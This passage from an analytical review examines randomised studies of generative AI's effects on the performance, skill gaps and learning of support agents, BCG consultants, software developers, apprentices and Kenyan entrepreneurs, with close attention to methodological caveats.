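- Outages did not hit everyone. Agents who had logged in before a crash could keep receiving suggestions, so some of the chats counted as unassisted may have had help.

An outage resembles a designed test because agents did not choose it and could not prepare for it. They were also serving real customers, which few experiments can offer. But who lost the tool depended on the time of day, the server and when the agent logged in, and these may also affect which customers an agent meets. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by contrast, researchers randomly assigned people to practise fractions with or without AI, then withdrew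 it without warning and gave both groups more problems to solve alone. The outages give no sign that support agents in general became slower than they were before using the tool, but they are poor evidence of how much anyone learned.

### Other workplaces and the experts' share

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against generalising from one tool, one company and one occupation. The software that agents supported changed little, so old chats remained a good guide to new problems. Where products change quickly, a model trained on past chats could recommend outdated practices. A narrower gap between support agents is also not evidence about gaps between occupations.

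GPT-3 is now far out of date, and a newer model might help top agents too. But companies are also changing the job. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a randomised trial with 647 Alibaba workers in August 2024. An AI system dealt directly with customers on some standard issues, which made up under 10 per cent of all chats, while workers supervised it and took over when necessary. Chats became shorter on average, but customers gave much lower ratings to those the system was allowed to handle. Workers who took over did well when the chat had become too technical for the AI, but less well when the customer was already frustrated.

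Who gains may depend on how the work is divided between the AI and the agent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a trial with 40 sales agents in which a chatbot screened out uninterested customers before a person took over. Skilled agents gained more because the weaker ones were left with harder cases and took longer over them. A chatbot that removes the easy part of the job does not help newcomers with the hard part, as suggestions during a conversation do.

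The best support agents contributed more to the tool than they got back from it. Their chats helped train it, but the study describes no payment for this. The researchers had no data on individual pay, but managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's earnings. Managers also said companies often raise targets when too many agents meet them. If that happened here, a top agent whose output had not improved would find the bonus harder to earn, because a tool trained partly on her chats had helped her colleagues catch up. She would also have less reason to work out new solutions, which future versions of the tool would need as examples.

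## Consultants at Boston Consulting Group

The support agents' tool drew on past chats about one company's software. Consultants deal with a wider range of problems, and a general chatbot can solve one very well and get the next wrong. Two experiments at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy, found both benefits and limits. In 2023, consultants with GPT-4 wrote better product proposals than those without it, but they more often gave the wrong answer to a business case that researchers had designed to mislead the model. In 2024, consultants with ChatGPT did data science work outside their jobs, but afterwards they knew no more about data science than colleagues who had worked without it.

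### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) tested 758 consultants, about 7 per cent of BCG's non-managerial consulting staff, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. *Organization Science* published a revised version of the paper in 2026, with new grades and somewhat different figures.

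Of the 758 consultants, 385 developed a new product and 373 analysed a business case. To measure baseline ability, everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts (videos and documents). Nearly everyone who was offered GPT-4 used it (97.6 per cent), so the effect of being offered it is practically the same as the effect of using it. Honest effort counted towards annual bonuses, and supervisors learned who was in the top 20 per cent.

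The product developers had 30 minutes to invent a drink without AI. They then had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market, answering 18 questions that ranged from listing ten ideas to drafting a press release. They couldn't leave early, so the researchers measured speed by how quickly people reached the long final question. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The table gives the published results.

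| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Average grade | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

On average, GPT-4 made people 25 per cent faster and raised their grades by 32 per cent. In the 2023 version, which used two graders per answer instead of three, the rise in quality was more than 40 per cent. The gain also depends on who grades the answers and how. When design students with experience of footwear did the grading, the improvement was 36 to 39 per cent across all 18 questions, but only 12 to 14 per cent when they rated the creativity of each shoe idea separately. GPT-4 graded the control group's work more leniently, and its grades showed an improvement of 17 to 19 per cent.

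Like the writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment, many consultants submitted text that was almost entirely the chatbot's. Dell'Acqua and colleagues scored how closely each answer matched GPT-4's output, from 0 for completely rewritten to 1 for identical. The most common average score was about 0.87, which a person could reach by changing a few words. Consultants who kept more of the text got higher grades, and those with the prompting guide kept more. Some may have copied without thinking, while others may have refined their prompts until the answer needed no editing, but the scores don't distinguish these cases.

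### What the split by baseline ability can show

The best-known figures on who gained come from the 2023 version. Dell'Acqua and colleagues split the consultants who had GPT-4 into halves by their grades on the drinks task. Between the drinks task and the shoe task, the lower half's average grade rose by 43 per cent and the upper half's by 17 per cent. The team concluded that AI levels out differences in performance. They repeated this conclusion in the published version but left the two percentages out of the text.

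These percentages compare each half with its own earlier work on a different task, not with similar people who lacked GPT-4, so they don't measure the gains from assistance. Regression to the mean and the lower half's smaller starting grade could both exaggerate the difference between the halves.

Another result in the 2023 version suggests how much this could matter. Across all three groups, consultants who scored one point higher on the drinks task scored only 0.16 points higher on the shoe task. Suppose this relationship was the same with and without GPT-4, so that GPT-4 helped weak and strong consultants by the same amount, and suppose the two halves started at 4.0 and 5.0. The average grades in the 2023 version then imply the following.

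| Half | Drinks, no AI | Shoes, no AI | Shoes, GPT-4 | Change from drinks to shoes with GPT-4 | Gain from assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4.00 | 4.02 | 5.67 | +42% | 1.65 |
| Upper | 5.00 | 4.18 | 5.83 | +17% | 1.65 |

The starting grades are hypothetical, but the example almost exactly reproduces the reported 43 and 17 per cent without any narrowing at all.

GPT-4 may still have narrowed the gap. The figure of 0.16 is an average over people with and without GPT-4, and baseline ability may have mattered more to those without it. If baseline ability made no difference to work done with GPT-4, a one-point lead on the drinks task would have meant a lead of about half a point in the control group, which GPT-4 would have erased. Results for the two halves of the control group would show whether the gap narrowed, but the 43 and 17 per cent figures cover only people who had GPT-4.

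The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, reported that about 90 per cent of participants improved on the creative task and that they "converged" on a higher level of performance. The published grades show little sign of convergence. Their standard deviation was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the guide, or between 9 and 11 per cent of the average grade in each group. GPT-4 could have weakened the link between baseline ability and grades without narrowing the overall spread if it also created new differences, for instance between people who prompted it well and badly.

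BCG hires only about 1 per cent of applicants, so even the lower half of this sample would count as highly skilled in most workplaces. Comparing the two halves therefore provides little evidence about how GPT-4 would affect people who struggle with such work.

### A task built to mislead

The other 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional clothing company. For the baseline task, they recommended one of three sales channels. For the main task, they had up to an hour to decide which of the company's three brands (men's, women's or children's) it should invest in to increase its revenue. They received interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different answer. The researchers tested and revised the case beforehand so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if given only the instructions and documents.

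| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Persuasiveness and coherence, 1–10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Overall, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to choose the correct brand than those without it. (The published abstract gives this as "19%", but relative to the control group's success rate the fall is 23 per cent.) They also finished sooner, and graders who didn't know which brand was correct found their recommendations more convincing, whether the answers were right or wrong. A manager who took a well-argued memo as a sign of sound analysis would have been more easily misled.

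Consultants who received the prompting guide did worse than those who had GPT-4 alone, even though, according to BCG, the guide covered the technology's limitations as well as how to write prompts. The difference of about 11 points is only weak evidence that the guide did harm, because a gap that large could occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the guide had no effect. Dell'Acqua and colleagues observed that consultants who did badly with GPT-4 tended to adopt its output without questioning it. The guide may have encouraged this if it made the tool seem more capable.

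Neither version of the study splits the fall in correct answers by baseline skill, so it is unknown whether GPT-4 misled weaker consultants more often. Consultants who solved the baseline case were about 11 points more likely to solve the main one, but that figure averages over people with and without AI. Stronger consultants might have caught the error more often, or their share of correct answers might have fallen further because more of them would have been right without AI. Comparing the stronger and weaker halves would also have been imprecise, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way, nearly as large as the average fall.

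The size of the fall is weak evidence of how often AI misleads consultants at work, because the researchers tested a single case and designed it so that one model would fail. They had trouble finding a task that GPT-4 would fail and consultants would reliably pass, and models have improved greatly since. The more lasting result is that professionals doing familiar work did not notice when the tool was wrong, although they were free to ignore it.

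### Consultants attempt data science

Consultants in the jagged frontier study did the kind of work they had been hired for. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues instead gave consultants work for which BCG would normally bring in a data scientist. Most of these consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. The experiment ran in March and April 2024 and, like the jagged frontier study, used GPT-4.

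The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants, 493 to each group. Of these, 573 began the experiment, 298 with ChatGPT and 275 without. The main results on task performance come from the 487 people who completed both tasks, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without. Such losses can bias a comparison if different kinds of people drop out of each group. Of those who began, 87 per cent of the ChatGPT group and 83 per cent of the control group finished, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, the team recalculated the results assuming that the extra finishers in the ChatGPT group were either the best or the worst performers, and the gains changed little.

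Both groups began with 15 to 20 minutes of training through videos and interactive practice. The ChatGPT group learned to write prompts for technical problems. The control group learned to use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and Khan Academy, which offers free lessons. The instructions in the team's *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton* allowed the control group to search the web during the tasks but not to use ChatGPT. The experiment therefore compares ChatGPT with the help people would otherwise have found online, rather than with no help.

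Each person did two of three tasks, chosen at random, with up to 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding:** write a program in Python to clean and combine two sets of customer data, then find the five customers with the highest average cost.
- **Statistics:** find mistakes in a plan for predicting which couples take out a mortgage, interpret graphs and calculate probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use past football results to build a model of how predictable each match was.

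BCG's data scientists and researchers at OpenAI designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would help people do them but would give wrong answers on its own. To set a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how many percentage points each group's average score was below theirs.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain from assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 below | 14 below | 49 |
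| Statistics | 32 below | 12 below | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 below | 26 below | 17 |

ChatGPT also saved about 9 minutes on coding and 14 on prediction, but no time on statistics. The earlier version of the paper described the consultants' coding as on par with the data scientists', because the margin of error for the gap between the two groups just included zero. The current version rejects the idea that the consultants performed as well as experts.

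The 49-point gain on the coding task is in the share of ten steps that people completed correctly, with harder steps counting for more. The team had planned to grade the task as right or wrong, but only five people with ChatGPT and nobody without it got the full answer. The prediction task had no single right answer, so consultants scored higher the closer their results came to those of any one of the data scientists, which means a good but unusual model would have scored badly.

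### Gains by coding experience

Wiles and colleagues compared people with and without ChatGPT at each level of coding experience, a comparison that the 43 and 17 per cent figures do not include. They grouped people by the experience they reported at registration, so luck on a first test could not distort the groups. But experience is only a rough guide to baseline ability on these tasks. The table shows the gain from assistance in percentage points, calculated from the results in the earlier version.

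| Coding experience | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 31 | 9 |
| Basics only | 42 | 17 | 14 |
| Competent | 51 | 16 | 27 |

The statistics task was the only one where ChatGPT clearly narrowed the gap between competent coders and people who had never coded. The competent coders led by 24 points without ChatGPT and by 8 with it. On the coding task, both groups gained about the same. On the prediction task, the competent coders appeared to gain more, which would have widened the gap, but the difference could be due to chance.

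Experience still helped people reach a high standard. With ChatGPT, competent coders scored 5 points below the data scientists on both coding and statistics, and 20 points below on prediction. BCG (2024) described people with moderate coding experience as fully on par with data scientists on two tasks, one of which involved no coding. Sack, one of the researchers, took this as support for learning to code, because it develops an engineering mindset. The results support this less strongly than they seem to. Competent coders were already far ahead in statistics without ChatGPT, probably in part because people who code have often studied statistics too. They also gained less from ChatGPT than people who had never coded.

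### What remained without ChatGPT

After the tasks, both groups answered up to five technical questions without ChatGPT. In the control group, 35 per cent knew how to filter rows of data in Python, and 91 per cent could work out the chance of three heads in a row. The ChatGPT group did no better overall. It scored between 7.5 points lower and 4.9 points higher, depending on the question, and none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The groups were 0.1 points apart on the Python question, although ChatGPT had just raised scores on the coding task by 49 points.

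Wiles and colleagues distinguish between being able to complete a task with a tool and knowing how to complete it without one. They found evidence only of the first, so they compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that strengthens the body only while someone has it on.

The evidence that people learned nothing is weaker than the comparison suggests. Nobody answered the same questions before the experiment, so both groups may have learned something, one from ChatGPT and the other from the web. The result shows only that people retained no more from using ChatGPT than from searching online, and even that is uncertain because the margin of error on the Python question was about 8 points either way. The questions were also few and short, and none asked people to write a program, as the coding group had practised doing. Three hours is little time to learn a new field, and people who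 program for a living, the subject of the next section, have far more opportunity to gain or lose skills. The team analysed the answers by which tasks people had done but not by coding experience, so it is unclear whether beginners retained more than experienced coders.

BCG has used the exoskeleton image more optimistically, to describe a tool that lets workers do more than either the person or the AI could do alone. The experiment did not establish that kind of synergy. ChatGPT alone would have given wrong final answers, but nearly everyone who used it for coding also got them wrong. The earlier version reports no score for ChatGPT's own attempts at the ten steps. BCG adds that workers may not know enough to tell when the tool has made a mistake.

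The consultants' calibration, meaning how accurately they judged GPT-4's reliability, supports that warning. After the tasks, both groups estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer seven questions correctly. It could answer three, such as writing code for a rotating flag, but not the other four, such as choosing the best move in noughts and crosses. The table shows the average estimates from the earlier version.

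| Questions | Control group's estimate | ChatGPT group's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three that GPT-4 could answer | 74% | 77% |
| Four that GPT-4 could not answer | 70% | 77% |

The control group could barely tell the two kinds of question apart, and the ChatGPT group could not. Training and up to three hours of use had made people more confident in ChatGPT without helping them recognise where it would fail. Those failures were specific to GPT-4 and are now out of date, but the consultants trusted ChatGPT more even though they had just worked on tasks it could not complete alone.

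## Software developers

Unlike the consultants who attempted data science, programmers who use AI for software work are in their own field. AI has saved them a lot of time in some trials and slowed them down in others. In 2022, freelancers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a person types, wrote a small program in less than half the time taken by those without it. In 2025, experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. Newer tools have probably reversed that result, but the gain has become hard to measure because many developers refuse to work without AI. Trials have also had conflicting results on whether people who program with AI end up understanding less.

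### Early trials of GitHub Copilot

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues reported the first controlled trial of Copilot with professionals. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server, a program that answers requests for web pages. A randomly chosen 45 had Copilot, while the other 50 could search the web as usual. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed, and timing ended when the code passed twelve automatic tests. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 56 per cent. Because the sample was small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 89 per cent.

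Peng's team tested Copilot on a task that suited it, writing a basic web server. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code the model was trained on. Two members of Peng's team worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot.

Whether Copilot helped experienced developers more depends on how experience is measured. It saved about 8 minutes less for each extra year of professional coding, which suggests that beginners gained more, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.06). But it saved about 12 minutes more for each extra hour that developers normally spent coding per day.

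Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied 4,867 developers in their ordinary jobs. In trials between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams before the rest. Using Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests, which are finished pieces of code submitted for colleagues to review, by 26 per cent.

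The true gain from Copilot could plausibly lie anywhere between 6 and 46 per cent, despite the large sample. At Microsoft, developers submitted no pull requests in 63 per cent of weeks. Only 8.5 per cent of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders five months later raised the share to 42.5 per cent. Soon afterwards the control group began asking for Copilot, and Microsoft ended the trial early. The published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* adds that results varied between the three companies.

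Only Microsoft supplied data on seniority. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, output rose by 27 to 39 per cent among recent hires and junior staff, and by 8 to 13 per cent among longer-serving and senior staff. Regression to the mean can't explain this difference, because the researchers grouped people by hire date and job level rather than by an early score. But pull requests are a less complete measure of a senior developer's work. Senior staff often review what juniors submit, so more code from juniors may mean more work for seniors that pull request counts don't include.

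### Seniority at Google and on GitHub

A trial at Google is sometimes cited as evidence that experienced developers gain more from AI. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to work with or without three AI coding features (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Each engineer had to add a service for recording messages to an existing set of ten files, which is closer to everyday company work than writing a small web server from scratch. The engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for seniority and working habits, the team estimated that AI cut the time by 21 per cent, with a margin of error from 40 per cent less time to 3 per cent more.

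The Google trial does not establish that more experienced engineers benefited more from AI, although Imas's (2026) review, *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, reports that they did. Senior engineers were faster in general, by about 15 per cent for each step up the job ladder, but that is a difference in speed, not in the gain from AI. The gain was slightly larger for senior engineers, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 70 per cent of the time. Engineers who coded for five or more hours a day appeared to save 35 per cent of their time with AI, compared with 13 per cent for the others, but that difference could also be due to chance.

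Imas also describes a much larger study by Chen and Stratton, who followed about 100,000 engineers at 500 firms that bought coding assistants at different times. The tools made engineers 8.7 per cent faster at completing tasks. As in the smaller study, senior engineers gained slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither study found a clear difference by seniority, whereas junior staff at Microsoft clearly gained more.

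Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues measured AI use among programmers in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), later published in *Science*. They trained software to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 2024, AI wrote 41 per cent of the functions contributed by Americans who had just joined the site and 28 per cent of those by the most experienced users. When the same developer went from using no AI to having it write 30 per cent of their functions, their contributions rose by 2.4 per cent.

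Daniotti and colleagues reason that, other things being equal, heavier AI use among newcomers should narrow the gap between junior and senior developers. That follows only if the same amount of use helps both groups equally, which the 2.4 per cent rise can't show because it is an average across all users. Developers also chose when to use AI, so some of the rise may reflect projects or periods in which they would have written more code anyway.

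### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

In the first half of 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers of well-known open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

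As in a crossover design, each developer worked both with and without AI. The task list was fixed before random assignment, so nobody could look more productive by splitting the same work into more pieces. This is a risk when researchers count pull requests.

The developers completed 246 tasks. Unexpectedly, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

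| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged the effect of AI on those times, which is harder to judge because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, although Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear.

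People can also underestimate the benefit. In the Copilot trial, users estimated their productivity gain at 35 per cent on average, but they had finished in less than half the time the control group took. The control group, which had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average estimate, so using the tool had apparently taught people little about how much it helped. Because people err in both directions, researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount. METR (2026), introducing a survey on AI use in May, also warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

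Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better, much as the support agents' tool had saved less time on familiar topics. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations for the slowdown as tentative because they examined 21 possible causes in a small sample. Since all 16 developers were experts, the trial can't show whether weaker programmers would have gained on the same tasks.

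### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task with little supervision. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
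| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates now point towards a speedup, but METR considers them unreliable and probably too low. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI.

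Withholding tasks on which AI helps lowers the estimate, even if the remaining tasks are still assigned by a fair coin flip. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 150 of 600 minutes, or 25 per cent. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks on which AI helps, it saves only 60 of the remaining 420 minutes, or 14 per cent.

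Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran an agent often worked on something else while waiting, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

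Selection affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. The 19 per cent slowdown therefore applies to the well-defined tasks that developers were willing to submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for tasks and developers missing from the second trial and estimates a speedup of about 20 per cent. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large speedup, so the figure illustrates how much selection could matter and isn't a best guess.

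### Apprentices on tasks beyond their training

METR's developers had years of experience with their own projects. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues studied people at the start of their careers on work they had not been taught to do. They recruited 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools and gave a randomly chosen group ChatGPT Pro accounts. The others worked without the internet, as they would in their final exams. Everyone first did a baseline task without AI, then attempted one task from the curriculum and two that required the skills of a junior software or network engineer.

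AI raised apprentices' scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling them. The gain was largest on the task they had trained for and was 26 to 31 points on the two tasks beyond the curriculum. Part of the improvement came from apprentices attempting tasks they would otherwise have left blank, but among those who submitted an answer, the ones with AI still scored higher.

Gains tended to be larger on tasks that apprentices did badly on without AI. Brosch and colleagues note that this fits earlier findings that AI helps weaker workers most, but larger gains on hard tasks don't show that weaker apprentices gained more. They found no consistent difference in gains by previous schooling. Apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median generally gained more, mainly those who said they could use AI effectively rather than those who said they understood how it works. AI may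 therefore open a new gap between people who are good at using it and people who are not, although the first group may also differ in general ability or interest.

Immediately after each task, the apprentices answered four comprehension questions without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT did no worse overall, and on several tasks they did better. This is encouraging, but the comparison favored ChatGPT because apprentices working without AI couldn't search the web when they got stuck, while the control groups in the Copilot trial and the consultants' data science experiment could. The questions also didn't measure what the apprentices remembered later.

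### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that using AI reduced developers' understanding of a tool that was new to them. They recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

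The AI group averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz and the control group about 65 per cent, a difference of 0.74 SD. (Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the control group's score as 67 per cent in its summary, but the reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

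The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time limit may hide some of the benefit, since four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The averages conceal large differences in how people used the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and identified six patterns.

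| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

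The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, as high as the group without AI, and the twelve in the first three averaged about 33 per cent. Asking for explanations may protect learning, and it took only a few minutes longer than full delegation. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers. The groups of two to seven people are also too small to rank the patterns reliably. A trial that randomly assigned people to ask for explanations or delegate would better show whether asking for explanations protects learning.

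The control group did better at every level of coding experience, but only four participants had less than four years of it, too few to show whether beginners lose more than experts. Earlier pilots showed that it is hard to stop online participants from using AI. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of people told not to use AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings in the second reduced this only to about 25 per cent. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

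The German apprentices and the developers learning Trio may have had different results because they differed in how much they could do without AI. Most developers in the control group finished both tasks, so AI replaced useful practice. Some apprentices without AI left the harder tasks blank, so apprentices with AI had less practice to lose and could learn from seeing a solution.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had reached elite student competitions. The study suggests that these competitions, which forbid AI, select people who used it to support their practice rather than replace it. Users chose whether to practise with AI, so those who were already improving slowly may have turned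 to it more.

### Delegating a data analysis to an agent

People can delegate much more to an agent than to a chatbot. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company use a coding agent while thinking aloud. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave, a task that a company had used in hiring data scientists.

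The task's data didn't record who had left, so people had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent would create a label for "likely to leave" from certain columns of the data, then predict that label from the same columns. The model appeared to be more than 90 per cent accurate, but it had only learned the rule the agent used to create the label. Of the 15 people who got as far as building a model, 11 made this mistake without noticing.

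People who delegated more completed more of the task but understood less of what they handed in. Two designers submitted complete analyses but could not answer any of the questions about how their models worked. The eight participants with the most data science expertise finished less of the task than the twelve novices but averaged 51 per cent for understanding, compared with 22 per cent for the novices. The experts more often broke the problem into steps and questioned the agent's choices. Even so, three of the eight scored zero, and the experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent.

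Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants with a good understanding of their work scored 62 per cent for validity and the others 51 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. The original hiring task had allowed several days, and the study's short time limit favoured delegation on completeness because people who stopped to check the agent's work ran out of time.

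The participants' impressions again matched their results poorly. Those who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their finished work, but graders rated it no higher. Novices also tended to overestimate how closely they would be involved. Seven of the twelve left more to the agent than they had said they usually would, and none left less.

Everyone then spent half an hour without AI, looking for flaws in a plan and a finished analysis that the researchers had prepared. Seventy per cent noticed that the analysis wrongly left out people who had not adopted the tool it was evaluating. Nobody noticed that its text discussed a negative relationship when the correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. These results show that even experts can miss an error when finding it requires checking a written claim against the numbers, but because no group did the main task without AI,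 they can't show whether using the agent made people less careful.

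## Kenyan entrepreneurs and student debaters

In most experiments so far, weaker performers gained more from AI than stronger ones, or the researchers found no clear difference. Two randomised experiments, one with small business owners in Kenya and one with student debaters in Spain, suggest the opposite. AI had no clear average effect in either, but people who were already doing well appeared to gain more than the rest. A paper on scientists at a large company seemed to show the same pattern on a bigger scale, but MIT disowned it in 2025.

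### An AI adviser on WhatsApp

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Their businesses included food stalls, poultry farms, clothes shops and internet cafés. The researchers randomly gave 322 of the owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4 and instructed to suggest cheap, practical steps. Each answer contained three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one. The other 318 received business guides from the International Labour Organization. People rarely read such guides, but handing them out meant both groups had been offered help.

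Owners could ask the adviser anything about their business, as often as they liked. About 85 per cent used it at least once, and half of those users sent nine messages or fewer. The researchers surveyed everyone three times before the adviser became available and four times in the two months afterwards. They combined owners' reported weekly and monthly revenues and profits into a single index, then split the owners into halves by their earlier scores on it.

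| Owners | Effect of access to AI | Margin of error | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 SD | −0.06 to +0.16 | +3 to 4% |
| Weaker half | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |
| Difference between halves | 0.27 SD | 0.06 to 0.48 | |

In the version that *Management Science* later published, the team puts the weaker half's loss at nearly 10 per cent.

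Regression to the mean can't explain these results, because the team compared each half of the AI group with the corresponding half of the control group. The team also averaged three surveys to measure baseline ability. Self-reporting is a bigger worry, since owners grateful for the adviser might have exaggerated their profits. That could inflate the stronger half's gain, but it would not make weaker owners report losses.

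Some of the control group probably used AI as well, which would make the measured effects too small. According to Otis and colleagues, 36 per cent of the owners were already using ChatGPT at least once a week. (The team's 2026 magazine article instead puts the share who had never used a generative AI tool at 80 per cent, and the two figures can't both be right.)

### Opposite effects behind an average near zero

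When the average effect is close to zero, the effects in two equal halves of the sample must roughly cancel out. If one half appears to gain, the other will appear to lose, even if AI had no effect on anyone. Opposite signs alone are therefore no evidence that AI affected the two halves differently. The evidence depends on whether the difference between the halves is larger than chance would produce, and on how many other ways of splitting the sample the researchers tried.

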